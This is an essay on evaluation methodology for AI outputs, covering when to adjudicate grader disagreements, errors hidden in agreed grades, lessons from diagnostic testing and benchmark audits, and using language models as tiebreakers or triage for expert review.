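HealthBench physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Sending only those cases to an ordinary third reader brings the total to 2.225 readings per item, compared with 3 if three people grade everything. For 1,000 answers that take ten minutes each, that saves about 129 hours. If the adjudicator costs four times as much as an ordinary reader, the total cost per item equals that of 2.9 ordinary readings, so most of the cost saving disappears. The two approaches cost the same when f × c = 1, where f is the split rate and c is the adjudicator's cost relative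 to an ordinary reader's. At this split rate, c is about 4.4.

| Share of items adjudicated | Total cost with c = 1 | Total cost with c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, as for students near the pass mark in Pennsylvania | 2.07 | 2.28 |
| 22.5%, as for splits in HealthBench | 2.23 | 2.90 |
| 52%, as for the Enem in 2013 | 2.52 | 4.08 |
| 79%, as for any difference in Pennsylvania | 2.79 | 5.16 |

The evaluator should measure c on disputed items, because they probably take longer to grade than others. The third reader also can't start until both first grades are in, which adds a delay that the formula leaves out.

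When two readers grade pass/fail, calling a third only when they disagree gives the same result as taking a majority of three on every item, because a third vote can't overturn two matching ones. This holds as long as knowing that an item is disputed doesn't change the third reader's grade.

The same shortcut works for some grades on a longer scale. If the evaluator only needs to know whether most readers would pass an answer, a third reading can change the result only if the first two grades are on opposite sides of the pass mark. If she wants the median of three grades, she needs a third reading only when the first two differ, because two identical grades fix the median. The shortcut fails for the mean. If two physicians each give an answer a 4 and a third gives it a 1, the mean falls to 3.

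### Rubrics with many criteria

A rubric with ten pass/fail criteria gives two graders ten chances to disagree. If each criterion splits 22.5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one split is:

1 − 0.775¹⁰ = 0.92

A trigger of "any difference on any criterion" would therefore send about 92% of outputs to adjudication. With five criteria, it would send 72%. Independent splits at a rate of about 27% per domain would produce the 79% in Pennsylvania, where essays had five domains. In practice, splits tend to cluster on difficult outputs, so the share sent to adjudication would usually be lower than this calculation suggests. It would also be much lower for factual criteria like *MKA*'s. If graders disagree on only 0.3% of criteria, the trigger would send about 3% of outputs with ten criteria to adjudication.

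Having the adjudicator settle only the disputed criteria saves less time than it seems to, because she still has to read the output. Suppose reading takes half the grading time and the ten criteria share the other half equally. If disagreements on different criteria are independent, she reads 92% of the outputs and judges an average of 2.25 criteria per output, counting the outputs she doesn't read. Including the two original graders, the total work equals 2.57 full gradings per output, compared with 2.92 if she judged every criterion on the outputs she read.

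Fewer outputs need adjudication if the trigger is a difference in total score rather than a split on any single criterion. If each criterion is worth one point and neither grader is more lenient than the other, totals differ by three points or more on about 9% of outputs, and by two or more on about 30%. Most splits on a criterion are either the only one on that output or offset by another in the opposite direction.

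Important disagreements can cancel out in the total score. One physician might fail a treatment plan on its dose and pass its tone, while another does the reverse. Their totals match, so nobody adjudicates the dose. The Enem addresses this by setting a threshold for each criterion as well as for the total. Evaluators of AI outputs can instead choose one or two decisive criteria, such as whether the advice is dangerous, and adjudicate any split on those. With one decisive criterion and a threshold of three points on the total, about 28% of outputs would go to adjudication. If an ordinary third reader grades those, the average would be about 2.28 readings per output.

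The decisive criteria should be those that could change what someone does with the result. If failing any one criterion fails the whole output, every criterion is decisive, and the evaluator will have to either pay for many adjudications or write criteria that graders can apply more consistently.

### Grading only some items twice

Many programmes save money by double-reading only a sample of responses, which works well for measuring agreement. In the 2000 reading tests of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US survey of school achievement, a second scorer read 25% of responses to measure agreement and help supervisors monitor the scorers, according to *Reading Interrater Reliability*.

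Measurement Inc.'s objection applies when a programme also corrects the scores in the sample. In the company's example, two students write answers of similar quality. Casey's answer is among the 20% that are read twice. It gets a 0 and a 1, then a final score of 1 after a supervisor reviews it. Leila's answer is read once and gets a 0. The company suggests either resolving every response after two readings or adjusting scores statistically for differences between raters. It also recommends mixing in answers that experts have already scored, and rescoring the work of raters who do badly on them.

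Measurement Inc. sells scoring, so it has a financial interest in what programmes decide, and its paper gives no data on how many students gain or lose. A second reading can also lower a score, though the example shows only the benefit. If Casey's first score had been the 1, a supervisor might have lowered it to 0. The two students are still treated unequally, because only Casey's score gets a check.

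The company's alternatives don't fully avoid the problem either. One is to rescore responses whose two scores are far apart, but a programme can find such gaps only among the responses it scored twice.

In an AI evaluation, the serious risk is checking one model's answers more often than another's. Suppose 80% of each of two models' answers should pass, and each grader independently misgrades 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. If one person grades all the older model's answers, that model scores 74%. If two people grade the new model's answers and a third settles the splits, the error rate falls to 2.8% and the new model scores 78.3%. The new model appears more than four points better only because more people checked its grades. An evaluator who can get two readings for only some answers should therefore use the same share, chosen at random, for every model.

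### Choosing a threshold from pilot data

An evaluator can copy Hill's method on a smaller scale. She draws perhaps 200 answers at random from all the models and has three physicians grade each one independently, even when the first two agree. She then uses the grades to work out which answers each trigger would have selected and what the final results would have been.

She also needs something to compare the results with, ideally a reference grade from a separate panel with enough time to check sources. If that is too expensive, a second team of three can grade the same answers, as in Pennsylvania, but she will learn only which trigger makes the results more consistent.

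Suppose the pilot produces these invented results, with a pass mark of 3.5. The majority of three settles the selected answers, and the mean of two settles the rest:

| Trigger | Answers selected | Wrong pass/fail results | Extra readings per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | – |
| More than one point | 24 (12%) | 19 | 4.8 |
| Opposite sides of the pass mark | 36 (18%) | 14 | 3.6 |
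| Any difference | 90 (45%) | 14 | 9.0 |

Adjudicating every difference takes 54 more readings than adjudicating only grades on opposite sides of the pass mark, and gives the same pass/fail results. Adjudicating only differences of more than one point sends fewer answers to a third reader, but some of these are answers that both physicians failed or both passed. The error counts are net figures, since a third reader can also turn a right result into a wrong one.

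The evaluator must decide whether removing an error is worth 3.6 readings, or 14.4 if the adjudicator costs four times as much. It may not be when ranking models over thousands of answers, but it almost certainly is when checking for dangerous advice. In that check, the evaluator should also count wrongly passed answers separately from wrongly failed ones and give the wrongly passed ones more weight. Sinharay, Johnson and colleagues (2023) formalize this choice in *Targeted Double Scoring of Performance Tasks Using a Decision-Theoretic Approach* by assigning a loss to each kind of wrong decision and a cost to each extra reading. They found that refining the existing rule for one test in live use would save a substantial amount.

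If 18% of 200 answers trigger adjudication, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 13% to 23%, so the budget should allow for 23%. The evaluator should set the threshold before live grading starts, just as a Delphi panel's definition of consensus should be set in advance.

A pilot isn't always worth the money. Sending 18% of answers to a third reader instead of 45% saves 1,350 readings in an evaluation of 5,000 answers, but only 135 in one of 500, which is fewer than the 200 third readings the pilot used. A small evaluation that needs only pass/fail results can skip the pilot and adjudicate only when the two grades fall on opposite sides of the pass mark. If both grades are on the same side, they already form a majority, so a third reading can't change the result.

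## What errors remain when only disagreements are adjudicated?

When an adjudicator reviews only split grades, every wrong grade that the initial graders share becomes final. These shared errors can easily outnumber the adjudicator's mistakes, and the agreement rate doesn't show how many there are. To estimate the number, an evaluator has to check some of the items the graders agreed on, preferably a random sample.

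If both physicians had passed the fever answer because neither thought of a baby under three months, the senior adjudicator would never have seen it. Similarly, clinical trials that recheck only suspected events don't review events that nobody suspected.

### Counting the errors that nobody flags

Suppose two graders each get a share e of pass/fail items wrong, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on e² of the items. Correlation adds a second term:

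share that both get wrong = e² + ρe(1 − e)

Each grader is also wrong alone on some items, and those items produce the splits:

share of splits = 2(1 − ρ)e(1 − e)

If two graders each get 10% of 1,000 items wrong and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7% of items, or 37, and they disagree on 126. An adjudicator who settles 10% of the disagreements wrongly leaves about 13 more errors. About 50 of the final grades are then wrong, and roughly three-quarters of those were never flagged because the graders agreed.

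| Correlation of errors | Agreement | Concordant errors | Splits | Adjudicator's errors | Share of remaining errors never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 10 | 180 | 18 | 36% |
| 0.3 | 87% | 37 | 126 | 13 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 64 | 72 | 7 | 90% |

Adjudication still helps in all three cases, since a single grader would have left 100 errors. At a correlation of 0.3, however, even a perfect adjudicator would remove only 13 of the 50 remaining errors, because the other 37 are among the 874 items on which the graders agreed. Under the beta-binomial, a common model of correlated errors, having a third person grade those 874 items and adjudicating any new disagreements would expose about half of the 37 errors. The third grader would make the same mistake on the rest.

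An evaluator can't work out the number of concordant errors from the number of splits. The same 126 splits could come from graders who are each independently wrong 6.8% of the time and share about 5 errors, or from graders who are each wrong 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, and share about 133.

### Missed errors in medical chatbot answers

Cecil and Freedman give an example in *Beyond Majority Vote*. Their first annotators were medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers. At least two of them read each of 1,741 sections of chatbot answers that contained a factual claim. They disagreed on 402 sections, agreed that 6 contained an error, and agreed that the other 1,333 did not. If the researchers had adjudicated only the disagreements, those 1,333 sections would have counted as error-free.

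The researchers also asked GPT-5 to look for errors, and it flagged another 389 candidates, including some in sections that only one annotator had read. The researchers added 8 sections in which only the annotators had reported an error, and 35 from answers in which the chatbot had been told to insert a factual error but neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had noticed one. Medical experts and fact-checkers then judged all 834 sections in this pool. The medical experts found errors in 692 (83%) and the fact-checkers in 596 (71%).

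An individual annotator had found only about a fifth of the errors recorded in the resulting reference labels. The medical professionals among the first annotators found a smaller share than the students and AI researchers did. One possible reason is that the professionals could rely on what they already knew, while the others had to find at least one source to guide their judgements.

The errors that the annotators missed also made GPT-5's flags look almost always wrong. When the researchers took the annotators' unanimous labels as correct, only 2% of the sections that GPT-5 flagged were counted as containing an error. After adjudication, the figure was 90%. The 2% implies that GPT-5 had flagged roughly 250 of the 1,339 agreed sections. If even half of those flags were right, the error rate among the agreed sections was about 9%, compared with the 0.4% that the annotators reported.

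Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, another dataset of annotated chatbot answers. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the dataset's annotators had treated as correct, and medical experts found errors in 78% of them. However, some of these errors, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, may have been too minor for MedExpert's annotators to count.

### Limits of the chatbot evidence

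These results don't show how often agreed sections contain errors that everyone missed, because the adjudicators saw a pool weighted toward errors and never judged a random sample of agreed sections. The researchers had also asked for factual errors in about a quarter of the chatbot answers, so errors were probably more common than in ordinary use.

The adjudicators' verdicts are uncertain too. Two medical experts judged 114 of the sections and agreed on 81% of them. But they called nearly everything an error, so much of this agreement could be due to chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.05. Medical experts and fact-checkers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

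Some of the gap between the annotators and the adjudicators exists because they defined errors differently. The first annotators were told that checking references was not part of their task, and missing information did not count toward their error label. The adjudicators sometimes counted reference problems and missing information as errors.

GPT-5 also passed about 170 sections of the pool in which the medical experts found errors. Human annotators had caught some of these errors, so replacing them with GPT-5 would have revealed more errors overall but missed some that the annotators caught.

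### Discrepant analysis in diagnostic testing

Medical researchers argued about a similar problem in the 1990s. New DNA-amplification tests for chlamydia seemed likely to detect infections that the standard method, growing the bacteria in culture, would miss. Green, Black and Johnson describe how researchers therefore ran further tests on specimens that were positive on the new test but negative in culture, reclassified the confirmed ones as infected and recalculated the new test's accuracy. This became known as discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution.

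The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains what can go wrong in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. In its invented example, 220 people take a new test and an older, imperfect one:

| New test | Older test | People | People who have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
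| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

Suppose a perfect third test settles the nine disagreements and shows that the new test was right in eight. If the researchers correct the older test's results in those eight and assume that all the matching results are right, the new test seems to have detected 45 of the 46 people with the condition, or 98%. In fact it detected 44 of 51, or 86%. The older test also missed six of the seven people the new test missed, so nobody rechecked those six.

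Agreement between the tests also appears to rise from 95.9% to 99.5%, much as the nearest-pair rule inflates agreement between essay graders.

Supporters of discrepant analysis had a reasonable argument, because leaving the reference test's errors uncorrected also biases the result. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical test that detects 98% of cases but appears to detect only 67% because the reference test makes mistakes. Some researchers claimed that discrepant analysis was usually the less biased way to estimate specificity, the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected that claim and called the method biased and unscientific.

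Hawkins and colleagues concluded that neither approach is always less biased. Discrepant analysis always raises the estimates, but whether this brings them closer to the truth depends on how the older test's errors are distributed. They proposed checking some of the matching results as well. In its guidance, the FDA makes a similar recommendation and says it knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by resolving only the disagreements, even with a perfect third test.

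Checking only disagreements can be enough to choose between two graders, though. In the FDA's example, the new test was right in eight disagreements and the older test in one, so the new test made seven fewer mistakes. Cases where the tests agree can't change that difference, because both are right or both are wrong. But the disagreements alone don't show whether the new and older tests made 1 and 8 mistakes or, as in the example, 8 and 15. An evaluator choosing between two automatic graders on a pass/fail task may therefore need only a reliable adjudicator for the disagreements, but she has to check agreed items too if she wants to publish either grader's accuracy.

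A detector also has an advantage if its own flags helped decide which items to recheck. Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine more times with the same prompt but did not adjudicate the new flags. Against the medical experts' labels, the share of its flags that counted as correct fell from 90% to a median of 82%. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real errors in sections that no adjudicator had seen, and a competing detector would be at the same disadvantage.

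Some diagnostic studies still use the corrected results to measure accuracy. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* retested specimens on which two respiratory virus tests disagreed, then evaluated both tests against the majority result of all three. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated disagreements, but calculated accuracy from the original results. AI evaluators could likewise publish the original grades and report the adjudicated disagreements separately.

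### Thailand's retinopathy screening programme

In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) measured how much it can matter to adjudicate only disagreements. They compared an algorithm with 13 human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's screening programme for diabetic eye disease. Retina specialists reviewed every photograph on which the algorithm and the human grader disagreed and at least one of them saw moderate or worse disease. Where the two agreed, their shared grade became the reference grade.

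The researchers knew that this could exaggerate accuracy, so the specialists also reviewed a random 5% of the agreed photographs. They agreed with the shared grade 96.2% of the time on whether the disease was moderate or worse. The researchers then estimated what the results would have been if the specialists had reviewed every photograph:

| Share of moderate or worse disease detected | Agreed grades assumed correct | Adjusted using the random sample |
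|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 96.8% | 86.2% |
| Human graders | 73.4% | 61.1% |

The algorithm's estimated miss rate rose from 3.2% to 13.8%, even though fewer than 4% of the agreed grades were wrong. Only about 12% of the photographs showed moderate or worse disease, so a small error rate among the many photographs that both the algorithm and the human graders had passed added a lot of missed cases. The algorithm's lead over the human graders barely changed, from 23 to 25 percentage points.

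The two sets of figures imply that about 10% of the cases of moderate or worse disease were missed by both the algorithm and the human graders. If their misses had been independent, that share would have been 0.138 × 0.389, or about 5%. The correlation between their misses is therefore roughly 0.3, as in the example of 1,000 items. Two physicians with similar training might well share more of their errors than a physician and an algorithm do.

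These estimates depend on fairly few overturned grades. The specialists also tended to choose the more serious grade when they were unsure, so some of the cases that both seemed to miss may have been borderline. But the adjusted figures are probably a better guide to the algorithm's accuracy than the originals, which count every agreed grade as correct.

### Rechecking only failures in SWE-bench Verified

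An evaluator who rechecks only the problems a model failed can make a similar mistake. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems drawn from real software projects and graded by automated tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

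They found serious faults in 82 of these problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, such as a function name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include. The faults remained even though three experts had independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

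The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty, but it doesn't give a rate for the other 362. It was also much better suited to finding tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept wrong ones. If a test is too lenient, models tend to pass it consistently, so the problem won't be selected for review.

Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 problems, but the tests wrongly fail 40 of its solutions and wrongly pass 20. Its reported score is 80% and its true score is 84%. If an evaluator reviews only the failures and corrects all 40 errors, the score rises to 88%, which is four points too high instead of four points too low.

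OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark rather than correct scores in this way, partly because some of the problems and solutions had appeared in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details from the software's release notes. Reviewing only the failures would not have revealed this.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement benchmark, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum user who reports auditing the whole set estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The two estimates may be based on different definitions of a faulty task.

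### Auditing a random sample of agreed items

In the example with 1,000 items, the graders agree on 874 and split on 126. Suppose the evaluator has an expert panel audit 150 of the agreed items, chosen at random, and the panel finds 6 wrong grades. That is 4%, which suggests about 35 concordant errors among the 874. The panel also rechecks a random 50 of the adjudicated splits and finds 5 wrong. The evaluator then weights each error rate by the number of items in its group:

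estimated wrong grades = 874 × 6/150 + 126 × 5/50 = 35 + 13 = 48

The estimated error rate for the final grades is therefore 4.8%, close to the 5% expected in this example. The estimate is still imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the error rate among agreed items runs from about 1.8% to 8.5%, or 16 to 74 concordant errors.

The weighting matters because splits are 13% of all items but 46% of those reviewed. Suppose the evaluator wants to know how often Grader A was wrong. The adjudicator overrules A on 63 of the 126 splits, and the panel finds 6 errors in the 150 agreed items it reviews. Pooling these results gives an estimated error rate of 69 in 276, or 25%. Weighting them scales the panel's 6 errors up to about 35 across all 874 agreed items. The estimate is then 63 + 35 = 98 errors in 1,000 items, or 9.8%, close to A's true error rate of 10%.

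Hawkins and colleagues give formulas for the uncertainty in such estimates. In their invented example, a new test and an older one are each used on 3,000 specimens, and a perfect test then checks 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results. The new test appeared to detect 90% of cases when judged against the older one, but these 800 checks raised the estimate to 95.6%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. A simple random sample would have required about 1,450 checks. An audit of this kind can therefore raise a grader's apparent accuracy as well as lower it.

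Auditing the 150 agreed items in the earlier example adds about 7% to the grading time if an audit takes no longer than an ordinary reading. An evaluator who cares most about dangerous advice could audit more of the answers that both graders passed than of those that both failed, as long as she weights the two groups separately. If she is comparing models, she should also sample each model's agreed answers separately, because the graders may both favor one model's fluent style.

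### When the audit finds no errors

Finding no errors doesn't mean that there are none. If a share p of the agreed items is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n items contains no errors is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper bound on the error rate with 95% confidence:

upper bound = 3 / n

| Agreed items audited, with no errors found | Upper bound on the error rate | Upper bound on errors among 874 agreed items |
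|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 87 |
| 150 | 2% | 17 |
| 300 | 1% | 9 |

These bounds assume that the auditors notice every error in the items they check. If they notice only a share d, the bound becomes 3 / (n × d). The first annotators in *Beyond Majority Vote* found about a fifth of the errors. If auditors with that detection rate checked 150 items and found nothing wrong, the error rate could still be as high as 10%.

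The auditors therefore need an advantage over the original graders, such as more time, access to sources or different training. The evaluator can estimate d by planting known errors among the audited items, although obvious errors would make the auditors look better than they are. Mixing the agreed items with disputed ones also helps keep the auditors from assuming that an item is sound because two colleagues agreed on it.

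Correcting only the errors that the audit finds leaves most of the errors in place. In the example, fixing the six wrong grades would leave about 29 others among the agreed items that nobody audited. The evaluator should therefore look for a common cause. If four of the six answers failed to mention that young babies need urgent care, she can search all the agreed items for questions about feverish children and have a paediatrician grade those again. If the six errors have nothing in common, she can either pay for more readings or publish the estimated error rate with the results.

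## Can a language model break ties or choose what experts review?

A language model can probably help decide what experts should review, but there is little evidence that it can reliably break ties between experts. Most tests of model tiebreakers use items on which two models disagree, and physicians may not disagree on the same items.

A model could break the tie on the fever answer by reading it and choosing pass or fail. A model used for triage would only decide whether a senior physician reviews the answer. A model could also propose a grade and a reason, such as a fail because the answer doesn't say when to see a doctor, and the senior physician would accept or reject the proposal.

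### Accuracy on split items

Evaluators usually validate a model judge by how often it agrees with people across all items. This is the wrong measure for a tiebreaker, because most of those items don't need one. Suppose two physicians agree on 874 of 1,000 pass/fail grades and split on 126. A model matches the reference grade on 97% of the 874 agreed items, and its accuracy on the splits varies:

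| Accuracy on the 126 splits | Splits settled wrongly | Overall agreement with the reference grades |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63 | 91% |
| 70% | 38 | 94% |
| 90% | 13 | 96% |

The model in the first row looks like an excellent grader, but it breaks ties no better than a coin flip. Its overall agreement differs by only five percentage points from that of a very good tiebreaker.

A model that breaks ties sometimes has to beat a baseline accuracy higher than 50%. If 65% of split answers deserve a fail, a rule that fails every split answer is right 65% of the time without using a model. The evaluator can test a model on old split answers that a careful panel has already settled, without showing it the panel's decisions. She needs a lot of them, because if a model gets 60 of 100 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 50% to 70%.

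Whether a model can help break a tie also depends on why the physicians disagree. It can point to a line that one physician missed, but if they weigh the same risk differently, its vote only adds a third preference, which it may then apply to every similar answer.

### Tiebreakers for other models

*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) used a third model to break ties, much as an exam board uses a third reader. Two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, judged whether an answer was true or false by comparing it with a reference answer. If they disagreed, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the answer independently, and the majority decided. All three models are now old.

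The majority vote of three graduate students served as the standard. For Llama's answers to one set of questions, kappa with that vote was 0.86 for Mistral, 0.89 for Llama and 0.84 for GPT-3.5, but 0.91 for the combined procedure. GPT-3.5, the tiebreaker, was the weakest of the three judges, so the improvement probably came from its making different mistakes from the other two. Badshah and Sajjad also report that arbitration raised kappa from 0.47 to 0.77 on this dataset. But 0.47 is far below the kappa of either of the first two judges alone, so it may cover only some of the answers.

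Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, followed a similar framework, which they call CLEV and attribute to Badshah and colleagues. Two models tagged the concerns raised in each of 257 research papers. A third model settled disagreements by checking the papers, so it had evidence to use as well as the first two models' tags. The researchers then checked the tags for all 257 papers by hand and looked for concerns the models had missed, so the third model's decisions weren't final.

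In both projects, the first votes came from models. DAFE's questions had factual answers and references, so many of the splits probably came from simple mistakes by one judge. When two experts have read an answer carefully and still disagree, their dispute is likely to be harder to resolve.

### Questions the judge can't answer itself

A model may do worst on the questions where an evaluator most needs a tiebreaker. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect. Most of the questions were on business and finance, written by financial professionals. The researchers then gave model judges pairs of one correct and one incorrect response and asked which was correct. They separated the questions each judge had itself answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

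These are GPT-4o's kappas with the experts:

| Reference answer given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o judged responses well only on questions it could answer itself. It did worse when given its own wrong answer as the reference, while an expert's answer restored most of the agreement.

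Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% of responses on which the three experts had no consensus or mostly chose "not sure". Their results therefore don't show how the model performs on the items on which experts were most divided. If those items are also hard for the model, its agreement with experts on the rest will be a poor guide to its value as a tiebreaker.

Each finance question and its reference answer took about an hour to create, clean and verify. It is quicker for an expert to check an answer written by a model. On questions GPT-4o could answer, five judges had an average kappa of 0.61 when given its verified answers as references, compared with 0.69 with experts' answers and 0.46 with no reference. Checking is essential because deliberately wrong references lowered kappa to 0.21. Krumdick and colleagues also found that 15 of 40 reference answers written by GPT-4 for an existing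 benchmark were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

A reference can settle a tie between experts about a dose, but not a tie about how much a missing warning matters. When a model uses a reference to break a tie, it applies a grade that the reference's writer already decided.

Newer models can answer more questions, so the weakness that Krumdick and colleagues found should affect fewer items. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1 chose the correct response in 71.7% of the pairs in JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult factual and reasoning questions, while GPT-6 Astra chose it in 93.1%. But on 200 general chatbot responses with no reference, GPT-5.4 matched existing human labels for hallucination only 56% of the time, though its average stated confidence was 96%. Guessing would have matched about half. Some of those labels may be wrong, and the researchers didn't try GPT-6 on this sample. Still,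 grading the fever answer is more like this task than like picking the correct solution to a maths problem.

### People and GPT-4o at Waterloo

*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a model on disputed grades. It compared people with GPT-4o in judging whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in an AI-written answer. The people who graded from scratch matched GPT-4o on 56% of 6,742 items.

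Another person then graded 537 of the disagreements from scratch. The sample included some items that people had graded unaided and others that they had graded after seeing GPT-4o's label.

| How the first person graded | New grade matched GPT-4o | New grade matched the first person |
|---|---|---|
| Without seeing GPT-4o's label | 51% (kappa 0.29) | 31% (kappa −0.03) |
| After seeing GPT-4o's label | 52% (kappa 0.27) | 37% (kappa 0.07) |

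GPT-4o matched the new grade more often than the original graders did, but only about half the time. A new grade chosen at random from the three options would match GPT-4o a third of the time, and the original graders equally often. In the second row, the original graders had seen GPT-4o's label and overruled it, but the independent person agreed with GPT-4o more often than with them.

This doesn't show that GPT-4o was right. The first graders tended to be strict, giving "no support" to 47% of the disputed items, while the independent person gave "full support" to 50%. When GPT-4o disagreed with an unaided grader, it gave the higher grade about 70% of the time, so a lenient third person would tend to agree with it even if it was wrong. The study had only one independent person and no further check on that person's grades.

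A model could point graders to evidence they missed. Thakur and colleagues describe cases where people missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also describe mistakes by GPT-4o, such as treating police and security specialists as the same thing or overlooking the end of a sentence. A person can check for both kinds of mistake by rereading the passage, which is safer than counting the model's judgment as a vote.

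### Choosing what experts review

For triage, a model doesn't have to know the right grade. It only needs to pick out items that are more likely than others to need an expert. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement among models for this. Six models from six providers classified 6,595 things that tutors had said to students, using an early codebook, a set of written rules for applying the labels. The researchers scored disagreement on each item with a formula called normalised vote entropy:

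disagreement = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here p is the share of models that chose a given label, n is the number of models, and the sum runs over the labels chosen. With six models, a unanimous vote scores 0, a 5–1 split scores 0.25, a 3–3 split scores 0.39, and six different labels score 1.

Two education experts then labelled 120 disputed items between them and explained each choice. They couldn't see the models' votes. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used their labels and reasons to rewrite the codebook. The researchers tested this codebook against others by having the six models apply each one to 4,032 items that the experts had already labelled:

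| Codebook | Experts' time on the revision | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | None | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by a model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Rewritten by a model, then checked in part by experts | 0.9 hours each | 52.0% or 53.7% |
| Rewritten from experts' answers to a model's questions | 3.0 hours each | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Rewritten from experts' labels and reasons | 2.8 hours each | 64.9% |
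| Experts' own final version | Six months of work | 57.8% |

The two accuracies in the third row depend on whether the entries that experts didn't check kept their early wording or the model's.

The comparison with six months of work is easy to overinterpret. The experts had finished that work before they labelled the 120 items, so their reasons drew on what they had learned from it. They had also written their codebook for people, while the study tested how well models could use it.

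Experts in the study also never labeled randomly chosen items, so its results can't show how much of the improvement came from the choice of items. There is separate evidence that model disagreement identifies hard items. On 825 items from the start of the project, the majority vote of three models became less accurate as their disagreement rose. But the models were classifying tutoring, and this signal may be weaker for chatbot advice. In HealthBench, the known features of a case predicted little about whether physicians would disagree.

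An evaluator could try triage by having several models grade 1,000 chatbot answers and giving physicians the ones on which the models differ most. She should add a random sample to measure whether triage finds more errors than chance, and because the models may all make the same mistake. She should also include answers on which the models agree with one another but not with the physicians, since comparing human grades with a model's has exposed errors that several annotators missed.

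### Accepting confident grades and escalating the rest

Triage can also depend on one model's confidence. Li and colleagues tested JEV, a cheap judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict. They showed it each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the two probabilities that response A was better. If a verdict had a probability of at least 0.9, they accepted it. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra judged the pair without seeing JEV's verdict.

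Li and colleagues fixed the rule before testing it on 1,610 pairs from two benchmarks. They used stricter thresholds in a later live test on 570 pairs from two new sets.

| Pairs | JEV alone | JEV with escalation | GPT-6 alone | Share escalated | Fee compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, ordinary preferences (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, difficult questions (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
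| Both (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41% |
| Live test (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The combination could beat GPT-6 because JEV was right on some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong. The combination saved much less on harder material because JEV had low confidence on most pairs.

These pairs went to a stronger model, so the table doesn't show what would happen if experts received them. In that case, the model's fee would matter much less than the share of items escalated. GPT-6 costs about $12 for 1,000 judgements, probably less than a physician would charge for one ten-minute reading. If two physicians take ten minutes each per item, grading all 1,000 items takes 333 hours. Grading them would take 105 hours if 31.5% were escalated and 247 hours if 74% were.

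Experts also couldn't correct errors on items they never received. In the 1,610-pair test, the escalated pairs contained 85% of JEV's errors. The other 15%, about 1.4% of all the pairs, would have remained even if experts had judged every escalated pair correctly.

Confidence is least useful when something misleads the judge without lowering its confidence. Li and colleagues tested JEV on pairs from another benchmark, RM-Bench, in which the wrong response was more elaborately written. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, JEV's error rate was 7.9% on these pairs, compared with 1.5% when the better response was more elaborate. On chatbot responses with no reference, JEV's confidence didn't distinguish its right verdicts from its wrong ones. If only low-confidence verdicts go to physicians, they might therefore never see a polished but dangerous treatment plan.

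### What a statistical guarantee assumes

To set a threshold, an evaluator needs some items with trusted labels. Li and colleagues used 100 pairs from each set in the live test. For each pair, they recorded d, which is 1 if only the combined procedure was right, −1 if only GPT-6 was right and 0 otherwise. They accepted a threshold only if:

mean of d − 1.645 × (standard deviation of d) / √n ≥ −0.02

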